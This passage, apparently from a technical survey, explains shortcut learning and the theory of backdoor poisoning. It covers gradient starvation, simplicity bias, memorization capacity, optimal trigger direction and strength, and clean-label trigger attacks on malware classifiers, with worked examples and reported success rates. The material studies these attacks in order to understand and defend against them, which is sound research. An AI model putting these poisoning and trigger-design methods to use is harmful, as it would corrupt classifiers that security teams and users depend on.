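Suppose $b_c = 1$, $b_s = 3$ and $a = 0.95$. The left side is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so the shortcut grows 2.7 times as fast as the core feature, even though it is wrong for one example in twenty. The two features push in opposite directions on those exceptions. Their margin initially falls at a rate of 1.35 − 0.5 = 0.85, so the model gets worse at them while its average loss decreases.

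| $b_s$ | $a$ | Core growth | Shortcut growth | Ahead at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.35 | shortcut |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | shortcut |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | core |
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.54 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | core |

With $b_s$ fixed at 3, training favours the spurious feature over the core one when $a$ exceeds $2/3$. With $a$ fixed at 0.95, it does so when $b_s$ exceeds about 1.11. If the spurious feature is no stronger than the core one, training never favours it, however well it correlates with the label.

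The condition describes only the beginning of training. In a numerical solution of the equations for the first row, the model is about 86% confident on the ordinary examples by time 2 (in units that depend on the learning rate). Loss on the exceptions rises from 0.69 to about 1.2 before falling, and the core feature catches up with the shortcut only at around time 20. Stopping training once the average loss looked good would leave a model that misclassified every exception.

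If $a = 1$, the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, so training never corrects the model's reliance on it. The two features' contributions keep growing in the ratio 3 to 1 for as long as training lasts, and the finished model follows the shortcut whenever the features disagree. Training accuracy is 100% throughout.

### Why the slower feature may never catch up

Each example's influence on training shrinks as the model fits it. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{yh})$, where $yh$ is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a shortcut has raised the margin of most examples to 5, their influence is about 75 times smaller than it was at first. The reduction applies to every feature in those examples, including the ones the model has not yet learned.

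*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that features common within a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, and $z_j^*$ the fully trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

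$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

In a simplified network with two features of different strength, making one feature stronger provably reduces how much the trained network uses the other. The proof assumes that the learning of the two features is coupled, meaning that the same examples contribute to both.

Their illustration uses points in two crescent-shaped classes. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes. The network now relied only on the horizontal coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, a different optimizer and a penalty on large weights all failed to restore the curve.

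Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature stays reliable, a network that soon stops learning the others will fit less noise, as Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge. Whether starvation protects a model or exposes it therefore depends on which feature becomes dominant.

### Simple features can beat more accurate ones

Besides strength, a feature can have the advantage of simplicity, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces the best decision rule needs when it uses only that feature. The rule needs one piece if a single cut-off separates the classes, and six if the classes alternate across seven bands of values.

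One of their datasets had 50 inputs. The first was simple but noisy, and the best rule based on it was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 determined the label perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the two classes. They trained six networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 neurons, and searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. Shuffling the simple input among the examples reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of chance, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the 49 perfect features.

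When the researchers deleted the simple input, the same kinds of network reached 100%.

This is unusually direct evidence that an extra feature can do harm even without an attacker. The noisy input was strictly redundant, since the other features already determined the label, yet including it lowered performance by about five percentage points. The dataset is artificial, though, and real tables seldom contain features that are both perfectly predictive and so hard for a classifier to use.

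A test with images gave a similar result. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, even though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs helped. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) does find networks that use the photographs. Its method treats the leading components of a network's spectrum as the network's most important features.

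In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) group strength and simplicity together as availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature. They distinguish this from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. In one experiment, the core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large in the input. Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative sums, relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this excess grew with depth. Linear models stayed close to the optimum.

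That last result seems to conflict with the worked example, where a linear model favoured the shortcut early in training. Training corrected this once the exceptions dominated the loss, whereas nonlinear networks seem to keep more of the early preference, which probably explains the difference.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for which feature a wide two-layer ReLU network favours. The network favours the feature with the larger $\alpha_i\mu_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is how much the input amplifies feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ is how far the feature's average lies from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. Accuracies of 90% and 85% correspond to $\mu$ values of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less accurate feature would need only about 1.24 times the other's amplification to be favoured. The rule doesn't give the size of the preference, which may be tiny near that threshold.

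A feature can be amplified by making it larger or by repeating it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image network relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour was less predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label, so availability and predictivity are hard to separate completely in practice.

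### How long the preference lasts

More data can help training favour the better features over a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections for the labels that the rule leaves uncertain. The length of the rule is fixed, but the list of corrections grows with the number of examples.

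Suppose the correct rule takes 900 more bits to write down than a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the correct rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 3,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, that number rises to about 11,100. If the shortcut has no exceptions, its description stays shorter however many examples there are.

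Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. As the theory predicted, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data. More data didn't always help. The watermarks were highly predictive, but using them required memorising many arbitrary patterns, so networks trained on little data relied on the digit shapes. With enough data, networks switched from these reliable shapes to the watermarks, which would fail in a new setting. An intrusion detector that memorises which machines send attacks may have the same problem.

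Earlier proofs about shortcuts relied on linear models or on approximations such as the NTK. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) removes that restriction for one task. The model is a two-layer ReLU network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. The correct rule is exclusive-or (XOR), where the label is +1 when two binary inputs differ and −1 when they match. Neither input correlates with the label by itself, so the network has to learn the combination. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a share $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

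In the proof, both the XOR rule and the shortcut grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a large head start because a single input already correlates with the label. Once the shortcut dominates, most examples have large margins and the XOR rule stops receiving a useful gradient. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

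The full result requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. When exceptions were common enough, the network did eventually learn XOR, but it kept the shortcut as well, in a separate group of neurons. In the simplified calculation, the XOR rule recovers at a rate of

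$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. Good accuracy later in training therefore doesn't mean that the network has discarded the shortcut.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about SGD in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. In their theory, computing each step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while small batches favour core features. The two results may be compatible, because the XOR proof requires very large batches, which behave much like the whole dataset. Li and colleagues also assume that separate groups of neurons for the core feature and the shortcut already exist.

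### Changing the optimizer

If training favours shortcuts because it learns features in order of strength, an optimizer that learns them all at once might avoid the problem. Muon, a recent optimizer used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4, comes close to doing this. Each update to a layer of a network is a matrix, which can be split into independent directions of different sizes. Ordinary gradient descent moves furthest along the largest direction. Muon makes the sizes approximately equal, so two directions with sizes 10 and 1 receive about the same step.

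In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared the Muon optimiser with SGD on handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each training image, whose position depended on the digit. A network could then identify the digit from either the handwriting or the pixel. To find out which it used, they tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

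The network trained with SGD learned mainly the handwriting, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the faint pixel. With a brighter pixel, the ranking reversed, and Muon did better on images without the pixel. Although a single pixel looks simple to a person, a faint one is a weak signal compared with the many pixels of a handwritten digit, so SGD learns it late. A bright pixel is strong enough for SGD to learn first. Muon treats strong and weak features more equally, which then gives the handwriting a better chance of being learned.

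Simplicity bias therefore helps a classifier when the dependable feature is stronger than the shortcut, but harms it when the shortcut is stronger. The comparison used the best accuracy each network reached at any point in training, measured on images without the pixel. A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no such images, so could not tell when to stop training.

### What another column adds

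Each added feature is another possible shortcut, and several weak shortcuts can together overtake a core feature. Fazla and Hashemi extend their condition to several spurious features by summing the terms $b_s(2a-1)$. Suppose three features each have strength $b_s = 0.5$ and agree with the label 90% of the time ($a = 0.9$). Each contributes 0.4, too little to overtake a core feature of strength 1, but together they contribute 1.2. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only one example in a thousand. Features from a common source, such as the minimum, maximum and mean TTL of a flow, will tend to be wrong together.

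Redundancy can also help the defender. In the linear example, three copies of the core feature have a combined strength of 3, which exceeds the shortcut's 2.7. Whether a wide table favours shortcuts therefore depends on which information it repeats.

A planted trigger differs from these features because it is rare. In the office's spam filter, 1% of the training messages had the code 88 and a false "not spam" label. If "code is 88" is represented as a column of zeros and ones, that column initially pushes a triggered message towards "not spam" by only 0.005, while the wording pushes it towards "spam" by 0.49. But as the filter fits the rest of the mail, the poisoned messages keep a large loss, and the code is the only feature that can reduce it. In clean-label poisoning, the wording already predicts the label and leaves little gradient for the code, which helps explain why such attacks need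 more examples.

Developers often standardise each column by dividing it by its standard deviation, which can remove the trigger's disadvantage. A rare trigger's column hardly varies, so its standard deviation is very small and dividing by it makes the trigger's values larger. With 1% of messages poisoned, standardising makes a code of 88 about ten times as large, and its initial pull rises from 0.005 to 0.50, slightly more than the wording's. Some defences rely on networks learning triggers early, and standardising is one way a rare trigger can become strong enough for that to happen.

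An added feature is a harmful shortcut only if it correlates strongly enough with the label for the model to learn it ahead of other features, is simple enough for the model to use, and becomes unreliable when conditions change. A constant column such as the mail-program code cannot meet the first condition unless an attacker makes it correlate with the label.

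## Do surplus inputs provably make a backdoor possible?

Surplus inputs provably make a backdoor possible for some classifiers, and an example with two inputs shows why. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 clean examples. Half lie at the point (1, 0) and are labeled "positive", and half lie at (−1, 0) and are labeled "negative". The first input determines the label, while the second is always zero and is therefore an irrelevant feature, like the office's mail-program code. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "positive" if the total is above zero.

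An attacker now adds ten examples at (−1, 2) with the label "positive". Going by the first input, these examples are really negative, and the 2 in the second input is the trigger. Weights of (1, 1) fit the whole training set:

| Point | Examples | Training label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 500 | positive | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 500 | negative | −1 |
| (−1, 2) | 10 | positive | −1 + 2 = 1 |

This classifier makes no mistakes on clean data, but it classifies any negative example as positive once the attacker sets the second input to 2. Every linear rule that fits all the training data has the same backdoor, because fitting the clean points requires $w_1 > 0$ and fitting the poisoned ones requires $2w_2 > w_1$.

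If the designer deletes the second input, the poisoned examples have the same remaining input, −1, as 500 clean examples with the opposite label, so no rule can separate them. The best rule still follows the first input and fails to fit the ten poisoned labels. The attack then only adds ten wrong labels to a thousand correct ones.

A perfectly redundant feature also makes a backdoor possible. If the second input is an exact copy of the first, the clean points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both inputs now vary and predict the label, but they always match in the clean data. The attacker adds ten examples at (−1, 1), again labelled "positive". Weights of (1, 2) give the clean points scores of 3 and −3 and the poisoned points a score of 1. Weights of (0, 1) also fit, and they are the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A training method that penalises large weights may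 therefore produce a classifier that ignores the original input and uses only the copy that the attacker tampered with.

Deleting either column removes the unused direction. If the designer keeps the original, the poison again amounts to a few wrong labels. But if the designer keeps the copy, the poisoned examples look like ordinary positives, and the classifier depends entirely on a value the attacker can set.

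The attacker must also be able to make the two columns inconsistent. If the designer's own software computes the second column from the first, for example by converting bytes to kilobytes, the columns will always be consistent.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when this kind of attack is possible in general. They assume that at least one rule available to the learner labels all clean data correctly, and that the learner picks a rule with the fewest training errors. The attacker takes random examples of one class, applies a trigger that leaves their true label unchanged, and adds them to the training set under the other label.

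Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules the learner can choose from, $h^*$ the true rule and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean data. The learner can memorize $k$ separate groups of inputs $X_1, \ldots, X_k$ if, for every way of assigning them labels $b_1, \ldots, b_k$, there is a rule $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ such that

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1.$$

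The *memorization capacity* is the largest such $k$, meaning the most extra groups of inputs the learner could label in any way while making no errors on clean data. In the first example, the point (−1, 2) is one such group, since weights of (1, 1) label it positive, weights of (1, 0) label it negative, and both label the clean points correctly. No second group can be added, so the capacity is 1.

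For a backdoor, the capacity includes only groups that the attacker can produce by applying a trigger to a whole class. Manoj and Blum prove that if this capacity is at least 1, some trigger succeeds with high probability, given enough poisoned examples, and that if it is 0, no attack can meet their conditions. A capacity of $k$ lets the attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

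The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is, up to a constant factor,

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs that may fail and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. Under these assumptions, a company that collects ten times as much clean data gains no protection, because the same number of poisoned examples still works at a tenth of the poisoning rate.

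The number of inputs does affect the formula, because it equals the VC dimension of linear rules of this kind. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05 and the constant ignored, the formula gives about 860 poisoned examples for 40 inputs and 2,480 for 121. Surplus inputs can therefore give an attacker more places for a trigger while also raising the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success. An attack can succeed with far fewer. In the two-input example, a single poisoned example would have been enough, because all the triggered inputs are identical.

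### Linear classifiers with unused directions

Suppose a table has $d$ columns but the clean data span only $s$ dimensions. The table with a duplicated column has $d = 2$ and $s = 1$. Manoj and Blum prove that if the attacker can add any fixed amount to any input, the memorization capacity of linear classifiers is at least $d - s$.

The proof constructs the backdoored weights directly. Let $R$ be the largest absolute score that the true rule gives to any clean example. The attacker picks a direction in which clean data have no component. The new rule keeps the true weights and adds a weight in that direction, chosen so that the trigger adds $2R$ to the score. Clean inputs keep their old scores. A clean negative example scores at least $-R$, so adding the trigger raises its score to at least $R$ and flips its label. In the first example, $R$ is 1 and the trigger is 2, so the added weight is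 2 × 1 / 2 = 1, which gives the weights (1, 1).

This attacker has to know which directions are unused. When $d$ is much larger than $s$, even that is unnecessary, because a random direction will do. On average, a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions has a share $s/d$ of its squared length inside the span of the clean data. If the data span 10 of 1,000 dimensions, the part inside the span has a length of about √0.01 = 0.1, and nearly all of the trigger lies in unused directions. Manoj and Blum show that this is enough once $d$ is at least of the order of

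$$\frac{s\log(s/\delta)}{\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance from the true boundary to the nearest clean example. The part of the trigger inside the span is then too short to carry an example across the true boundary.

If the data span 10 of 12 dimensions, about 0.91 of a random trigger's length falls inside the span. The capacity is still at least 2, but an attacker would have to find the two unused directions. The random-trigger result also holds only if the attacker can change every input by an arbitrary amount. This is plausible for the thousands of pixels in an image, but much less so for a table of network flows, where some inputs, such as the protocol, are categories that can't be shifted by a small amount.

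### Backdoors without a surplus column

Some classifiers have zero capacity for a backdoor. Manoj and Blum give the example of linear rules when the clean data fill a convex region, one without holes or dents, that contains every possible input. Any tilt of the boundary would misclassify some clean examples, so the clean data determine the rule completely.

Two columns that both vary are not enough to meet this condition. Suppose that clean positives fill the square where the first input runs from 1 to 3 and the second from −1 to 1. Clean negatives fill the mirror-image square, where the first input runs from −3 to −1. The data span both dimensions, so $d - s = 0$. The trigger adds 10 to the second input. Weights of (1, 0.5) give every clean positive a score of at least 0.5, every clean negative a score of at most −0.5, and every triggered negative a score of at least 1.5. The backdoor exists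 because the gap between the classes leaves room to tilt the boundary and the attacker can go far outside the second input's normal range. The bound $d - s$ can therefore miss backdoors that use ordinary, informative columns.

Flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when clean data fill every possible value. Manoj and Blum consider a single input spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rules that can switch their answer a limited number of times across that range. If the true rule switches once and the learner allows nine switches, the spare capacity is at least four, because each isolated exception uses two of the eight extra switches. Dropping surplus inputs cannot remove this capacity, because the classifier has only one input and needs it.

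Decision trees and neural networks are flexible in roughly this way. Høyheim and colleagues used a highest-TTL value of 66 as a trigger, which resembles such an exception because it was an unusual value in a column that also took ordinary ones. Removing surplus columns can reduce a linear classifier's capacity to zero in favourable cases, but a flexible classifier may keep some capacity in the remaining columns.

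### How large a trigger has to be

Memorization capacity treats a column that never varies the same as one that varies slightly, unless the classifier's rules distinguish them. It also does not measure how conspicuous a trigger must be. Manoj and Blum address trigger size in another result. Suppose the learner knows the distance $\gamma$ from the boundary to the nearest clean example, allows only weight vectors of length up to $1/\gamma$, and requires a margin of at least 1 on every training example. A trigger must then raise a negative example's score from −1 or below to at least 1. Because the weights are limited, the trigger must be at least $2\gamma$ long to do this. If the attacker's triggers are no longer than $\gamma$, then with enough poison every permitted rule makes training errors, and the learner can tell that something is wrong.

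In the first example $\gamma$ is 1. Fitting the clean data takes weights of length 1, but fitting the poison as well takes (1, 1), which has length 1.41. A learner with this limit could not fit both, and that failure would reveal the poison. If the trigger were 20 instead of 2, weights of (1, 0.1) would be enough, and their length is only 1.005. Limiting the length of the weights therefore helps mainly against small triggers.

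Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, asked which trigger of a fixed length works best. In their setup, each training example has a probability $\rho$ of receiving the trigger and the attacker's label. They count an attack as successful if, as the number of examples $n$ grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs is of the same order as a clean model's error.

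For classes with normal distributions, they prove that the best trigger points in the direction of least variance. Triggered examples do the least damage to clean accuracy, and are easiest to learn, when they land where there are few clean examples. Along a direction with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of clean examples further than $r$ from the centre falls roughly as $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$. If a clean model's error falls as $n^{-a}$, this overlap becomes equally small when

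$$r \approx \sigma\sqrt{2a\ln n}.$$

The required trigger length is therefore proportional to $\sigma$, apart from constants in the full proof, and grows slowly with the amount of data. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples doubles $\ln n$ and makes the required trigger about 41% longer.

If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, $\sigma$ is zero and Wang and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small trigger succeeds. This is consistent with the result about limited weights because the proof assumes that the learner's error on the poisoned data shrinks as quickly as it would on clean data, which a sufficiently flexible method can achieve with enough examples. The guarantee therefore describes what happens as the number of examples grows, and does not apply to every classifier trained on a few thousand rows. In the two-input example, a trigger of 0.01 would need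 a weight of about 200 to achieve a margin of 1, and a learner that penalises large weights would probably not choose that weight.

Their result connects redundancy to trigger size more precisely than $d - s$ does. Guyon and Elisseeff's two nearly identical features had a within-class standard deviation of √2 in the direction where they agree and 0.1 in the direction where they differ. By the formula above, a trigger that makes the features disagree can be about 1/14 as long as one that moves them together. Standardising the features doesn't remove this difference, because it comes from their correlation and not their units.

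Wang and colleagues illustrated the theory with two normally distributed classes centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with variances of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. They trained on 100 examples, about 20% of them poisoned, using triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles. Error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed along the second axis. That axis has the least variance, but it is also perpendicular to the line between the class centres, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two properties.

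They also placed a small square in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. Raising its pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale of 255, increased the attack success rate from 87% to 99%. Three newer attacks, designed to be hard to detect, changed low-variance dimensions more than the corner square did, relative to each dimension's normal spread.

### When a stronger training trigger fails

The corner square had the same brightness in training and testing, but an attacker who poisons data can choose a different strength for each. The size of a sticker on a real stop sign is limited, but the attacker can make the trigger stronger or weaker in the training images. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's strength fixed at test time and varied it in training. They found that attack success rises, peaks and then falls as the training trigger gets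 stronger.

In the two-input example, the attack can fail because the training trigger is too strong or too weak. Suppose the trigger at test time is always 2, and training finds the smallest weights with a margin of at least 1. With a training trigger of 2, the second weight is 1, and a triggered negative example scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the attack succeeds. With a training trigger of 20, a second weight of 0.1 is enough to fit the poison, and the same example scores −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 at test time, so the attack fails. Fitting a training trigger of 0.1 would take a weight of 20, and a learner that penalises large weights will leave ten examples misclassified instead.

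Flynn and colleagues derived the exact shape of the curve for a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights and the squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the margin and 1. The two classes have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, and the numbers of features and examples grow together. In the simplest case, where the trigger and the difference between the classes are perpendicular eigenvectors of that matrix, the average weight that the model learns along the trigger is

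$$h_v(\alpha) = \frac{\tau\varphi Q\,\alpha}{A(\lambda + \tau s_v^2) + \tau\varphi P\,\alpha^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the training trigger, $\varphi$ is the poisoning rate, $s_v^2$ is the variance of clean data along the trigger, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The factor $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the penalty, the covariance and the number of features per example. $A$, $P$ and $Q$ are positive and do not depend on the trigger's strength. The numerator grows with $\alpha$ and the denominator with $\alpha^2$, which produces the peak.

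The table applies this formula to the settings of one of their simulations, with 300 features, 5,000 examples and 20% of the data poisoned.

| Training trigger strength | Learned weight, variance 0.2 | Learned weight, variance 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The peak is at a strength of about 2 when the variance is 0.2, but at about 3.5 and little more than half as high when the variance is 1.8. At a training strength of 2, a test trigger of 0.65 in the low-variance direction moves the average negative example to the decision boundary, compared with 1.23 in the high-variance direction. The advantage of low variance fades as the training trigger gets stronger, because $s_v^2$ appears only in the part of the denominator that does not grow.

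Flynn and colleagues prove for the squared loss that when the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, its best direction is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. This is again the direction in which clean data vary least. A more general proof, which also covers the logistic loss, shows that a peak exists. The peak arises through the same mechanism as gradient starvation. A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit, and the penalty then keeps the trigger's weight small.

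A stronger trigger also reduces the damage to clean accuracy. Poisoned examples with a weak trigger look like clean negatives with the wrong label, so they distort the rule the classifier learns for ordinary inputs. Examples with a strong trigger are easy to separate from clean ones, so that rule recovers. In the theory, the effect on clean accuracy disappears when examples vastly outnumber features.

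Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, using about 9,600 training images, each with 3,072 values. They poisoned 5% of the data with a 2×2-pixel patch and kept the test trigger at a strength of 0.5 while varying the training trigger from 0 to 1.5. Logistic regression followed the theory closely, and a deeper network, ResNet-18, showed the same peak in attack success and the same rise in clean accuracy. They then replaced the patch with 20 eigenvectors of the image covariance, at equal strength in training and testing, and the low-variance directions again gave the most effective attacks. Each result is an average over 25 runs. The ResNet-18 tests are useful because the proofs do not cover deep networks, but two classes from one image dataset are limited evidence about malware or network traffic.

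Wang and colleagues found that larger triggers work better, which is compatible with the peak. They used the same trigger in training and testing, so a larger trigger also had more effect at test time.

### Evasion through an unnecessary feature

An older theorem appears to make a stronger case against surplus inputs, since it needs no poisoning. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, compared a trained classifier $f_1$ with an oracle $f_2$, the process that supplies the true labels. The oracle might be a person looking at a picture, or a virtual machine that opens a PDF file to see whether it does anything malicious. They call a classifier "strong-robust" if, for almost all pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

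$$\Pr\left[f_1(x) = f_1(x') \,\middle|\, f_2(x) = f_2(x'),\ d_2(x, x') < \delta_2\right] > 1 - \eta,$$

where $d_2$ measures distance using only the features that the oracle uses, and $\delta_2$ and $\eta$ are small. They conclude that a classifier with all the oracle's features and even one more is not strong-robust, however accurate it is.

This conclusion depends largely on how they measure distance. Suppose the oracle uses only the first input, and a classifier has weights of (1, 0.001). Changing the second input of a negative example from 0 to 1,001 makes its score positive. The oracle doesn't use that input, so the distance between the two versions is zero, and the classifier fails the test. A classifier with weights of (1, 1) also fails, but after a change of just over 1. If the second input could never exceed 10, the first classifier would be safe from this attack on the clean points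 and the second classifier would not. Both fail under a definition that allows unlimited changes to unnecessary features.

The theorem's conclusion also requires that an ignored input not count as one of the classifier's features. A classifier with weights of (1, 0), for example, receives the unnecessary input but ignores it, so it satisfies the definition of strong-robustness. Wang, Gao and Qi point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is strong-robust but useless.

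With that qualification, the theorem shows how irrelevant and redundant inputs differ. Suppose training on clean data finds the smallest weights that give a margin of at least 1. If the second input is always zero, its weight is also zero, so changing it at test time has no effect unless the attacker has first poisoned the training data. If the second input is a copy of the first, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), and an attacker can turn a negative example positive without any poisoning by raising the copy from −1 to anything above 1. A redundant feature can therefore expose a classifier to evasion as well as backdoors, whereas a constant one mainly exposes it to backdoors.

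### Counting columns and counting directions

The proofs about backdoors show that a suitable rule exists, or describe a learner that is certain to find one. Manoj and Blum assume that the learner can fit every training example. The office's spam data would probably also contain a few honest mistakes in the labels, and a method that tolerates some errors might treat the poisoned examples as further labelling errors. Simplicity bias can also lead a network to ignore features that would fit the data perfectly, although a trigger of one unusual value is about as simple as a feature can be. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as the poisoning rate shrinks towards zero, the case that matters most to an attacker who can add only a few examples to a large collection.

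The proofs also do not show that a classifier with more columns is generally easier to backdoor. Suppose a table has 40 columns and its clean data span 35 dimensions, which leaves five unused directions. Adding ten columns that vary independently raises both numbers by ten, so there are still five unused directions. If the ten new columns are instead sums or averages of existing ones, only the number of columns rises, and there are 15 unused directions.

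Columns that vary independently can even make a weak trigger less effective. In the simulation settings above, $\tau$ falls from 0.96 to 0.71 when the number of features increases from 300 to 2,500, with the same 5,000 examples and no class information in the new columns. Flynn and colleagues' formula then gives a learned weight about a fifth smaller for a weak trigger in the direction with variance 0.2. The attack success rate also depends on the noise in the other weights, which grows with the number of features, so this calculation does not show that the wider model is safer.

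An attacker may also be unable to reach some of the unused directions. If a table has separate columns for TCP and UDP, clean data never contain a flow marked as both, and an attacker can't send one either. In flows with a constant TTL, the minimum, maximum and mean are equal and the standard deviation is zero, so these four columns vary along a single direction and leave three unused. An attacker can reach many points off that line by changing individual packets, but can't produce a flow whose minimum TTL exceeds its maximum. Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues limit the trigger's length as a vector, but in a real table that length rarely matches how difficult the change is for an attacker. Changing one packet's TTL by one takes almost no effort, while a change of the same standardised size to the number of bytes sent might ruin the attack.

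## Do effective triggers use the features a model relies on or the ones it ignores?

An early backdoor attack on malware classifiers put its triggers in the most influential features, and later studies disagree about whether those or the least-used features work better. The office's mail-program code and the TTL attacks suggest that attackers might mostly hide triggers in the features a model uses least. If they did, deleting those features would be an easy defence.

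*Feature importance* is a measure of how much a model's output depends on a feature. For a decision tree, it can be calculated from how often the tree splits on the feature and how well those splits separate the classes. A method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) works for any model. It divides the raw score for each example $x$ among the features:

$$h(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j(x).$$

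Here $\phi_0$ is a baseline and $\phi_j(x)$ is the contribution of feature $j$. The feature's overall importance is the sum of its absolute contributions $|\phi_j(x)|$ over a dataset.

By this measure, a column that never varies has no importance, even in a backdoored model. In the earlier two-input example, where the backdoored classifier has weights (1, 1), the second input contributes 1 × 0 = 0 to the score of every clean example, but 1 × 2 = 2 when the trigger is present.

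An influential feature already affects the model's score, so an attacker may not have to teach the model much. However, the model also relies on that feature to classify clean examples, which limits how much poisoning can change the way the model uses it. This limit doesn't apply to an ignored feature, but the model must learn to use that feature from the poisoned examples alone.

### Triggers in influential features

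Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, argued for building triggers from influential features. Their attacker uploads harmless programs to the crowdsourced collections that security companies use to train classifiers. Antivirus engines label these files, so the attacker can't choose the labels and has to use clean-label poisoning.

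Most of their tests used EMBER, a dataset that describes Windows programs with 2,351 features. The main target was LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. When 1% of the 600,000 training files were poisoned, a trigger of eight influential features made the model miss more than 97% of the malware that a clean model had caught. Even at 0.25%, the best attack succeeded more than half the time. Attacks on a neural network needed larger triggers, succeeding about 95% of the time with 32 features and 99% with 128. The poisoning hardly changed accuracy on files without the trigger.

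The attack also worked on other file types, though less well. Triggers of 30 features succeeded 79% of the time against a PDF classifier when 1.5% of its training data was poisoned, and 57% of the time against an Android classifier when 2% was poisoned.

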